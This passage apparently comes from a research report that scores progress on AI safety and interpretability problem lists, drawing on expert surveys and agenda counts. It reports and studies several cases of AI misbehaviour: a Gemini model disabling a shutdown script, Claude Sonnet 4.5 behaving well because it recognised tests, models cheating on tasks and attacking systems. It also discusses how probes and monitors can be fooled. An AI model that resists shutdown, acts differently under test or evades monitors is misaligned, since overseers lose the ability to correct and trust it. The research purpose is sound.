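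If a team checks 10,000 features for a link with deception, and 1% of irrelevant features pass by chance, the team will find about 100 "deception features" even if the model has none. Statisticians know how to correct for this. A harder problem is that two explanations can fit the same observations equally well, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. If two parts of a network always switch on together in the test data, attributing a behavior to one part fits the data exactly as well as attributing it to the other. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but switching off one part at a time might.

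Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, so researchers would state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternative accounts of what the network computes. The proposal would bring interpretability closer to ordinary science, but it is a programme for future work, so validation remains at "proposed approach".

The best existing tests use a planted answer. In one experiment that Google DeepMind describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Success in such a test is hard to fake, so a lenient reader could raise the score to "partly working". But a goal planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and finding it does not show that every step of an explanation is right.

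Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be made of. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training selects some circuits over others and concluded that defining a circuit was the harder problem. Different definitions led to very different predictions.

The lack of a test affects other scores too. Splitting networks, describing parts, tracing circuits and automating the work all produce explanations, and it is hard to say that these methods work even in part if nobody can tell a correct explanation from a plausible one. If all four were not counted as partly working, the working share would be 19% in January 2025 and 25% in late 2026, while the approach share would not change. In Kuhn's terms, the field has many methods for its puzzles but has not agreed on what counts as solving one.

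### Monitoring with probes and translations

A probe used as a monitor avoids part of this difficulty because it only has to raise an alarm at the right time, not explain anything. Probes had already done this very accurately in models with planted backdoors, and Google DeepMind considers them effective monitors that need little compute.

The main danger is that a probe learns something that merely accompanies the concept. If all the deceptive texts in the training data are stories about liars, the probe may learn to recognise fiction. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a strategic lie. Researchers can check for this by altering the activations that the probe responds to. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the probe has probably found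 a correlate rather than a cause. The check is imperfect because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the altered part.

Newer tools describe activations in words, so researchers don't have to choose a concept beforehand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Leaving out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training pushes the first copy to include it.

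This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In practice, the descriptions read like plausible interpretations, and in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. For instance, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. They also found that AI agents were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had the tool.

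*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor. This is a serious objection to trusting any single description, but a weaker one when an auditor treats the description as a lead and checks it independently, as Anthropic's researchers did.

Other tools are also improving. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation in the middle of a network will make more likely later on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate estimate to each group, and giving little or no weight to groups that produced mostly noise. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

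*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Monitoring scores "partly working" because existing tools have found real problems in models that nobody had sabotaged. The score has an asterisk because tests with a known answer still use planted faults, so nobody knows how much the tools miss.

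### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Prediction was one of the original reasons for reverse engineering. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper whose writers hoped to explain known safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Interpretability would be harder to replace for prediction than for any other goal, because tests cover only the situations testers try.

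Researchers can make small predictions of this kind. Google DeepMind investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model had a set of maths problems to finish, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers predicted that a clearer instruction would fix the behaviour, and the model always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown came before everything else. But the prediction concerned only a slightly different prompt, and the team made it by reading the model's output, without looking at activations.

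*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan by the research organisation Transluce to build an AI system that answers questions about another model, such as when that model deliberately underperforms or whether it has an objective it would deny. Transluce would train the system on a large collection of experiments on that model, then reward it for correct answers to questions that people can verify, and finally teach it to answer in ordinary language. The plan specifies what to build and why it might work, so it counts as an approach. In July 2026, Transluce was still planning the work that would show whether the idea is feasible.

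### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to a highly precise MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had turned most of their attention elsewhere.

Google DeepMind calls its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". A project starts with a goal that matters for safety and a task on today's models that measures progress toward it. The team tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and develops something more complicated only if those fail. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

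The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all on Anthropic's existing tests, but largely because the model had become good at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted one activation from the other, which gave them a direction for "this is a test":

*v* = *x*(test) − *x*(no test)

They then reran the tests while subtracting a multiple of *v* from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of research on them.

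Google DeepMind attributes the change broadly to disappointing progress in full reverse engineering and to current models doing things worth studying that earlier ones did not, such as cheating on tasks and behaving differently under test. The team adds that most existing techniques struggle with these behaviours because the behaviours involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. Someone who had left interpretability out of the 2021 list because they doubted the mechanistic approach called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

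Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. It had long sought a complete account of how networks work, but Lindsey writes that it now focuses on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and such investigations often depend on finding out what a model was computing when it acted.

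The two teams disagree about the value of simple methods. For Google DeepMind's researchers, reading a model's reasoning was often enough. Anthropic's researchers are preparing for models whose written reasoning leaves out too much for this to work.

### The case for full explanation

Some researchers think the turn came just as the original goal was becoming easier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1, the image model on which much early research relied. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories,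 with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts that they would instead pack unrelated things together.

Language models also look more interpretable than expected. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

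If this is right, researchers can study networks directly, without first training an autoencoder that loses information. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions at any moment depend mostly on a small share of its neurons.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before people ignore it, and on what they count as one job. Labelling each neuron is also much less than explaining behaviour. If people understand 97% of neurons and a behaviour depends on 100 neurons chosen at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even then, they would have to understand how the 100 work together.

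Others defend full explanation without relying on new evidence. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging work by measured results crowds out understanding, because only work that beats a simpler method on the chosen task survives.

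Google DeepMind's team partly agrees. It thinks some researchers should pursue basic science, though its members disagree about how many. It expects too many to choose such work anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The disagreement depends largely on how much time is left. If dangerous systems are a few years away, a tool that catches some failures is worth more than a theory that arrives too late. But such tools give little assurance about failures nobody has thought to look for, and a full explanation might give more.

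### How to score a dropped problem

Splitting a network into parts, defining a feature and tracing circuits are the three problems most closely tied to full reverse engineering. If a scorer regards them as dropped, the late-2026 result depends considerably on how the scorer treats them.

| Treatment of the three problems | Approach share | Working share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave their scores unchanged | 94% | 50% |
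| Count them as progress, by marking them settled | 94% | 56% |
| Count them as failures, by marking them ruled out | 75% | 38% |
| Remove them from the list | 92% | 46% |

The scores should stay unchanged, and the change of goal should count as neither progress nor failure. A status describes what people know about a problem, and a laboratory doesn't add to that knowledge by deciding to work on something else. The problems don't meet the definition of "ruled out" either, because Google DeepMind's team says it can't exclude the possibility that the ambitious goals would succeed with more time and investment, and Anthropic still describes its team's goal as being able to explain the behaviour of language models. Removing the problems would be worse, since a field could then improve its record by giving up on its hardest problems.

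A dropped problem should change status only if researchers learn something that justifies the change. If further work confirms Cammarata's account, the problem of separating features from superposition was badly posed and should be scored "ruled out". That would be an advance, and direct study of neurons might then raise the score for splitting a network into parts. When a simpler method achieves what people wanted from a harder one, the result should count as progress on the goal rather than on the harder method. The subtraction that exposed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is evidence that researchers can control a model, but not evidence about how to divide a network into its parts.

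## Checking the scores against expert ratings and research activity

The statuses given so far come from one reading of the texts, so this section compares them with evidence that other people gathered for their own purposes. Some researchers have rated how much progress funding could produce on a problem, and others have counted the research projects aimed at it. Neither figure measures whether a method works, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a status is wrong, but it can show where a count of approaches would mislead a funder.

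### What 53 experts thought $10 million could buy

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They took their initial categories largely from the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues and revised them after consulting about 15 experts. Respondents picked the categories they knew, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

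The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of extra, targeted funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. Tractability here means the expected return on a fairly modest grant, so an area where nothing works yet but the next steps are clear and cheap can score higher than one with a working method that is expensive to improve.

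O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These five areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models get larger | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
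| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the experts' ten top-rated areas are about better tests for dangerous abilities. A test counts as an approach only when the problem is a lack of knowledge, so most of the experts' top choices are problems of that kind. The wording of the question may have favoured these areas, because measurable progress is easier to show on a test than on, say, a theory of deep learning.

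A few different ratings could change the ranking, because each area received only about five assessments. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it the maximum score. If one of them had chosen 3 instead of 5, the average would have been 4.33, the promise score 18.4, and the area would have come sixth. The result for monitoring agents is better supported, because nine people rated that area and gave similar answers.

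The choice of respondents probably raised the scores. O'Brien and colleagues picked papers that they considered good examples of work in each area, and mainly invited each paper's first author. In effect, they asked many people whether their own speciality could make good use of $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the answers. All 105 areas had published work to cite, so the survey, like the lists, mostly omits problems that nobody knows how to start on.

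O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because they had two or fewer ratings on either scale, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They had left out governance and other social questions from the start. The survey therefore provides very little information about the five sociotechnical challenges of 2024, apart from the choice of values for AI systems.

Of the 76 remaining areas, 62 (82%) averaged above the neutral score of 3 for tractability, but only 17 (22%) averaged 4 or more. Respondents thought progress was possible in most areas but were confident about it in only about a fifth. The results for the lists were similar, in that nearly every problem had an approach but far fewer had a partly working method, although the two sets of figures measure different things.

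### Tractability and status

If the statuses and ratings measure something similar, problems with a partly working method should have higher tractability ratings. Ten of the survey's areas are close enough to problems on the 2021 and 2025 lists for a rough comparison. The matches are a matter of judgement, and the survey's areas are often broader or narrower than the listed problems.

| Survey area | Tractability (ratings) | Closest listed problem | Status, late 2026 |
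|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured or latent abilities | 4.25 (16) | Emergent hazardous abilities, 2021 | Partly working |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 (4) | Backdoors, 2021 | Partly working |
| Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 (4) | Calibration, 2021 | Partly working |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.17 (6) | Tracing circuits, 2025 | Partly working |
| Validating interpretability methods | 4.00 (7) | Validating a description, 2025 | Proposed |
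| Better ways to learn what people want | 3.67 (9) | Goals that are hard to specify, 2021 | Proposed |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.43 (7) | Defining a feature, 2025 | Proposed |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 3.25 (8) | Honest outputs, 2021 | Proposed |
| Adversarial perturbations | 3.00 (4) | Adversarial attacks, 2021 | Proposed |
| Justifying the choice of values | 3.50 (4) | Value clarification, 2021 | No approach |

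The four areas with a partly working method average 3.73, and the five with a proposed approach average 3.47. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and it depends on which 2025 problem is matched to eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when its output doesn't reveal it. This area could equally well match monitoring a model for unsafe reasoning, which has a partly working method. The difference would then fall from 0.26 to 0.11.

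The ratings for interpretability show the opposite pattern. Respondents gave only 3.17 to feature and circuit analysis, where researchers can already trace circuits in narrow tasks, and 4.00 to validating interpretability methods, where there is still no agreed standard. This makes sense if they thought researchers had already found the easy results in circuit analysis, while a few good tests of whether explanations are correct would help everyone. They gave these ratings by March 2025, before Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned away from full reverse engineering. On this point, the survey was a better guide than the statuses to where the field would go.

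Opinion on circuits was also divided. The tractability ratings for feature and circuit analysis had a variance of 2.17, compared with 0.33 for validating interpretability methods. Raters disagreed most about AI systems designed so that people can verify them mathematically, the family of ideas behind davidad's proposed solutions. That area's 12 ratings had a variance of 2.97, so they must combine strong support with strong scepticism. The lukewarm average of 3.33 hides this, much as a single status hides a disagreement between two scorers.

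The strictest score on the 2021 list, which counts value clarification as having no approach, can stand with its asterisk, though the survey gives some reason to doubt it. Four respondents gave tractability ratings of 3.50 to the related area of justifying value choices and 4.00 to managing conflicts between different values, which ranked tenth for promise. The descriptions of these areas mention methods such as deliberation and optimising for several objectives at once, which could help people reconcile the values they already hold. It is less clear that these methods could help people work out what those values should be, which the 2021 problem requires.

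### Important areas that need more money

O'Brien and colleagues report that respondents considered eight areas highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Six are about securing AI systems, and two are about understanding what goes on inside them.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Closest challenge in the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | None |
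| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | None |
| How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | Understanding reasoning |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | None |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | None |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | None |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | Poisoning and backdoors |
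| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | Interpretability |

These figures are better described as "uncertain at this level of funding" than as "not tractable." Of the eight averages, four are above neutral, two are exactly neutral, and two are below it. The area on reasoning is among the survey's 15 most promising because of its very high importance score, even though its tractability of 3.50 is below the minimum of 4 that O'Brien and colleagues say they applied to that group.

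Five of the eight areas do not clearly match any of the 18 challenges from 2024. Anwar and colleagues wrote about how language models behave and how people use or attack them, while these five areas mostly concern the computers around a model and the people with access to them. Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's safeguards. Confidential computing keeps weights and data inside protected hardware even while a program is using them. A count based only on the 2024 challenges would leave out most of what these experts considered important and difficult.

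The other three do match a challenge, and evidence from the remaining two lists suggests a status for each. Researchers can trace some steps of a model's reasoning in narrow tasks. New tools that turn activations into text can reveal some of what a model represents but leaves out of its output. Microsoft's scanner finds many planted backdoors. On a generous reading, all three areas therefore have a partly working method by late 2026, despite ratings between 3.00 and 3.50 in early 2025. The respondents may have been too pessimistic, or progress may have cost much more than $10 million, since well-funded companies built several of the tools.

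The survey also describes approaches for the five security areas, such as encrypted storage for weights, systems that require several people to authorise access, and narrow interfaces that are simple enough to verify. Scored on their own, all eight areas would have an approach share of 100%, even though the experts singled them out as hard to advance. The security work is difficult mostly because of its size. Protecting a data centre against a hostile state takes engineers, new hardware and years of work, even when the method has already been described. O'Brien and colleagues suggest coordinated programmes lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million.

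Two of the survey's areas are nearly the same topic, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how noisy the ratings are. "Detecting modified models or poisoned data", listed under cybersecurity, got a tractability of 3.00. "Defending against poisoning and backdoors", listed under robustness, got 3.75, and its description also includes detection. Each had four ratings, probably from different people. The gap of 0.75 is almost three times the difference between partly working and proposed problems in the earlier comparison, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

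### Whether the most important problems are the hardest

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern a year later. They interviewed specialists from industry, government and civil society and held a workshop, with more than 20 participants in all. The participants ranked AI security priorities by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness.

The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first for importance, and an open collection of trusted security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective priorities were also among the ten most important: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Confidential computing, one of the eight hard areas in the earlier survey, ranked fourth for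 importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by a company that co-wrote the agenda, states that many of the most important priorities "also rank among the hardest to execute".

Irregular sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and some of the agenda's priorities could bring it business. One of these, a set of standards for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose the conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the recommendations. The conflict is a good reason to be careful with the rank of any single priority. It casts less doubt on the general pattern, since Irregular would gain little from a finding that the most important work needs governments.

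The pattern doesn't hold across technical AI safety as a whole. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the 40 areas with an average importance rating of 4 or more had an average tractability rating of 3.74, compared with 3.30 for the other 36. Experts rated the more important areas as slightly more tractable, although some may simply have given high marks on both scales to the areas they liked. Security is the exception, probably because so much of the work is beyond what a research grant can pay for. If that is right, a funder can't assume that neglected problems are hard or that promising ones are minor.

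### How older ratings turned out

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks gave each of 12 research areas one to three dots for tractability, and there has since been time for those ratings to prove right or wrong. Only the use of machine learning for cyber defence got three. Transparency (roughly, interpretability), cooperative AI and automated moral philosophy got one each, and the other eight areas got two.

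The top rating, given to cyber defence, was a good forecast. Cyber defence is the only problem on the 2021 list that, in late 2026, has a method whose partial success is undisputed. Woodside and Hendrycks reasoned that it was an application of existing techniques and might not need new fundamental research. This largely proved true once language models could read and write code well. The low rating for moral philosophy has also held up, because value clarification still has no approach.

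The low rating for transparency now looks too pessimistic. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in their 2022 post that the area had long struggled to find a solid approach and had missed its own goals, such as finding a function that someone else had planted in a model. Interpretability researchers have since made progress on that task, as Anthropic's tests on a deliberately misaligned model showed. But the area still has no agreed test for whether an explanation is correct, and Woodside and Hendrycks had already mentioned the criticism that transparency had no metrics.

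Cooperative AI shows how quickly tractability can change. In 2022, researchers could do little meaningful work on several AI systems making sequences of decisions together. By early 2025, they could run experiments with agents built on language models, and the six areas of multi-agent research in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had average tractability scores between 3.80 and 4.25. The raters and definitions were different, so the size of the change means little, but an increase is plausible. More capable AI systems made the research possible without anyone having to solve a safety problem first.

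The middle rating, two dots, was the least useful. Among the areas that received it, calibration and backdoors have since reached a partly working method, but on the evidence used here, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection have not. Because two-thirds of the entries got two dots, the scale can identify extremes but is little help in choosing among the rest.

### When methods exist but people don't use them

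More than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report calls the science "comparatively mature" in one area, protecting children and preventing image-based abuse, including "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Developers can filter abusive material out of training data, and tools can detect or label AI-generated images. According to the report, the main constraints are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that are too easy to remove.

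The last constraint is still a technical problem, because anyone can retrain a model with public weights and undo the unlearning. A fair status for the whole area would be "partly working method", with better results for models a company runs on its own computers than for models people download.

The report cites an estimate that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. It also concludes that developers could probably have prevented some other recent incidents with established methods. Such methods count towards a working share even when nobody uses them.

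The same report describes AI auditing as a developing but still immature field. This is compatible with the views of the experts who ranked evaluations highest. An immature area can be the best place for a small grant because basic improvements are still available. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggested as much, writing that anything that brought clarity to the science of evaluations would be enormously helpful. High tractability can therefore be a sign of immaturity, and a funder who wants quick results might sensibly prefer areas with a low working share.

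### Counting research agendas

Expert ratings are opinions about future work. The best count of work already under way comes from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, whose 2025 edition sorted a year of public research into about 70 agendas. An agenda is a group of projects with similar methods or aims, often spread across several organisations. The reviewers also noted which of 13 problems, adapted from davidad's list, each agenda might help with.

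| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Systems with different goals will seek the same means, such as resources | 8 |
| A system confined to a closed environment might escape | 8 |
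| A system with a goal has reason to resist correction | 6 |
| Finding a decisive way to prevent catastrophe that is also fair | 4 |
| Humans can't be equal parties to a bargain between superintelligences | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Preventing catastrophe may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

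Twelve of the 13 problems (92%) have at least one agenda, but only seven (54%) have five or more. The counts add up to 128 links between agendas and problems, with many agendas linked to more than one problem. The three problems with the most links account for 79 of them (62%).

These figures measure how much attention each problem gets. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* describes each link as the reviewers' "best guess" about which problem an agenda would affect if it succeeded. A link shows that somebody is trying something relevant, and 29 attempts would produce the same count whether they failed or succeeded. The values entry has 24 agendas, but none of the problems closest to it on the 2021 list has a partly working method, and value clarification has no approach.

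A problem can also have an approach but no agenda. davidad proposed a solution for plans too complex to understand, but the review counts no research towards that problem. Researchers may have neglected it, or they may not accept its premise of a single decisive plan.

Counting agendas also ignores differences in their size. The review roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on the large companies' everyday adjustment of models, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. Counting papers doesn't solve this either. The review lists 44 outputs for sparse dictionary learning, more than for almost any other agenda, and only three for pragmatic interpretability. Yet sparse dictionary learning disappointed Google DeepMind's team, while the simpler methods exposed hidden behaviour in a Claude model. In 2022, critics made a similar complaint about transparency research,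 which had received tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, without producing anything they considered solid.

The review also leaves out misuse, policy, automated cybersecurity and highly secure data centres, so most of the security areas that experts called important and hard would barely appear in it however many people worked on them. The reviewers acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics on which someone can already write a paper. Many lists leave out the vaguest problems for the same reason.

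The totals can't show a trend either. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2025 edition about 800, but the reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have brought the total to only about 360. Most of the increase must have come from a wider search, and the reviewers acknowledge that they looked harder.

Readers found errors in the data. AE Studio, a company whose work appears in the review, reported that three of its listed outputs had correct links but invented titles. A critique listed in the same entry didn't exist, and its address was an obvious placeholder. The reviewers had used language models to collect details, sort links and format the results, though they say they gave the models one simple task at a time and checked the output closely. These errors don't change the number of agendas, but they show that a made-up source could get through several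 rounds of checking. AE Studio couldn't tell how many other entries had the same problem.

### How many people work on superintelligence

Headcounts depend even more on which work is considered relevant. In June 2026 two researchers warned the alignment community that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence. This surprised many readers, because hundreds of people thought they were doing that.

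The most detailed reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising systems whose work is hard to check, on how training carries over to new situations, on interpretability, and on tests that provoke bad behaviour. The writer agreed that far more money goes into incremental improvements than into methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes. The writer defended incremental research by arguing that many of its techniques are likely to remain useful as AI improves, and that people may be able to align slightly superhuman systems first and use them to help with the next ones.

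Others questioned which research the two researchers had counted. They had apparently included one group's ambitious theoretical work on explaining neural networks but not similar research based on current tools, as if using today's models disqualified it. They had also counted research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. One critic pointed out that debate isn't expected to work at unlimited levels of capability, and that the training signal it produces may not be enough to align a system. On the other side, a commenter doubted that people who adjust a chatbot's instructions are meaningfully working on the same problem, but had no objection to such work for aligning current systems.

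Each estimate could be accurate under its own definitions. The underlying disagreement is about whether lessons from current systems will carry over to much more capable ones. Supporters of incremental work point out that most sciences began with trial and error guided by partial understanding. Their opponents doubt that trial and error could work on a system that nobody can stop after the first serious mistake. The second argument, if correct, is also a reason to give less weight to most of the "partly working" scores on the 2021 and 2025 lists, since nearly all of them rest on tests of current models.

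One alignment researcher responded to the warning by building a table with research agendas as rows and open problems as columns. Each filled cell gives the kind of evidence an agenda has produced that is relevant to a problem, such as a theory, a simulation or an experiment. The table is more informative than a count because it separates problems that people have only written about from those they have run tests on.

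Four columns were nearly empty. One covered whose values should matter as AI systems and people change. Another covered whether an AI system can trust a successor that it builds but can't fully verify. The third covered systems that coordinate without communicating, by predicting one another's reasoning. The last was extrapolated volition, the idea of guiding AI by what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

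An empty cell has several possible explanations:

- researchers have neglected the problem
- they no longer think anyone needs to solve it
- they have tried and given up
- relevant work exists under another name, or nobody has published it
- the person who made the table overlooked it

A funder should respond very differently to each of these explanations, but the table can't show which one is true. Its last row gives reason to take the final explanation seriously. That row covers the researcher's own project and seems to address every problem, but mainly because the researcher knew how each part of the project related to each column. The researcher warned readers not to take the row as comprehensive coverage. Other agendas might look just as broad if their own members filled in the cells. By late August, feedback from readers had already led to a revised table.

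## Reading the result as a measure of maturity

Nearly all the problems on the 2021 and 2025 lists have an approach, and up to half have a method that partly works.

| List | Scored as of | Approach share | Working share | Working share without disputable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML safety, 2021 (14 problems) | 2021 | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| | Late 2026 | 93% | 36% | 7% |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2025 (16 problems) | January 2025 | 94% | 44% | 19% |
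| | Late 2026 | 94% | 50% | 19% |

The scores are one reading of the texts. The last column drops every "partly working" score that a reasonable reader could dispute.

The approach share is almost useless for judging maturity. It is about the same for a broad list and a specialist one, and it did not change in five years, largely because of how authors choose their problems. The working share does change, but 36% or 50% means little without a comparison.

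### Lists from mathematics and neuroscience

Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 are the obvious comparison, because mathematicians have had 126 years to work on them. That period includes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

| Status in late 2026 | Hilbert's problems | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 | 9 | 39% |
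| Settled in part, or only on some readings | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 13, 15 | 7 | 30% |
| Open | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 | 5 | 22% |
| Too vague to settle | 4, 23 | 2 | 9% |

All 23 of Hilbert's problems were unsolved when he chose them, so the settled share started at 0% even though mathematics was already more than two thousand years old. The 2021 list's working share of 0% on publication is therefore no evidence that alignment was immature. Hilbert (1900) wrote in *Mathematical Problems* that a branch of science is alive as long as it offers plenty of problems, and that a shortage of them is a warning of extinction.

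In mathematics too, the share of problems settled depends on how problems are counted. The Riemann hypothesis is only part of Hilbert's problem 8, which also covers Goldbach's conjecture and other open questions about primes. Counting the parts of problems 6, 8 and 18 separately gives 28 problems and raises the settled share from 39% to 46%.

The proof also shows what an agreed test of a solution can do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By that evening, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, could report that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. A day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib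 communities certified that it met four criteria:

- experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis
- the code compiled
- the theorem that the code proved was exactly that statement
- several proof checkers accepted the proof

Alpöge had not published a version in ordinary mathematical language, so specialists accepted the proof before anyone could read an explanation of it.

Mathematicians agree on how to test a proof, but after more than a century they still disagree about whether some of Hilbert's problems are solved. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, Hilbert's first problem, and mathematicians dispute whether this settles it. The answer to the fifth depends on what Hilbert meant by a "continuous group". Alignment researchers should expect many more such disagreements, because most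 of their problems are worded more loosely.

Hilbert's tenth problem shows a flaw in the working share. Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Mathematicians count the problem as settled, but under the five statuses it would be "ruled out" and would lower the working share. Anyone comparing alignment with mathematics should therefore count problems shown to be unsolvable as answered.

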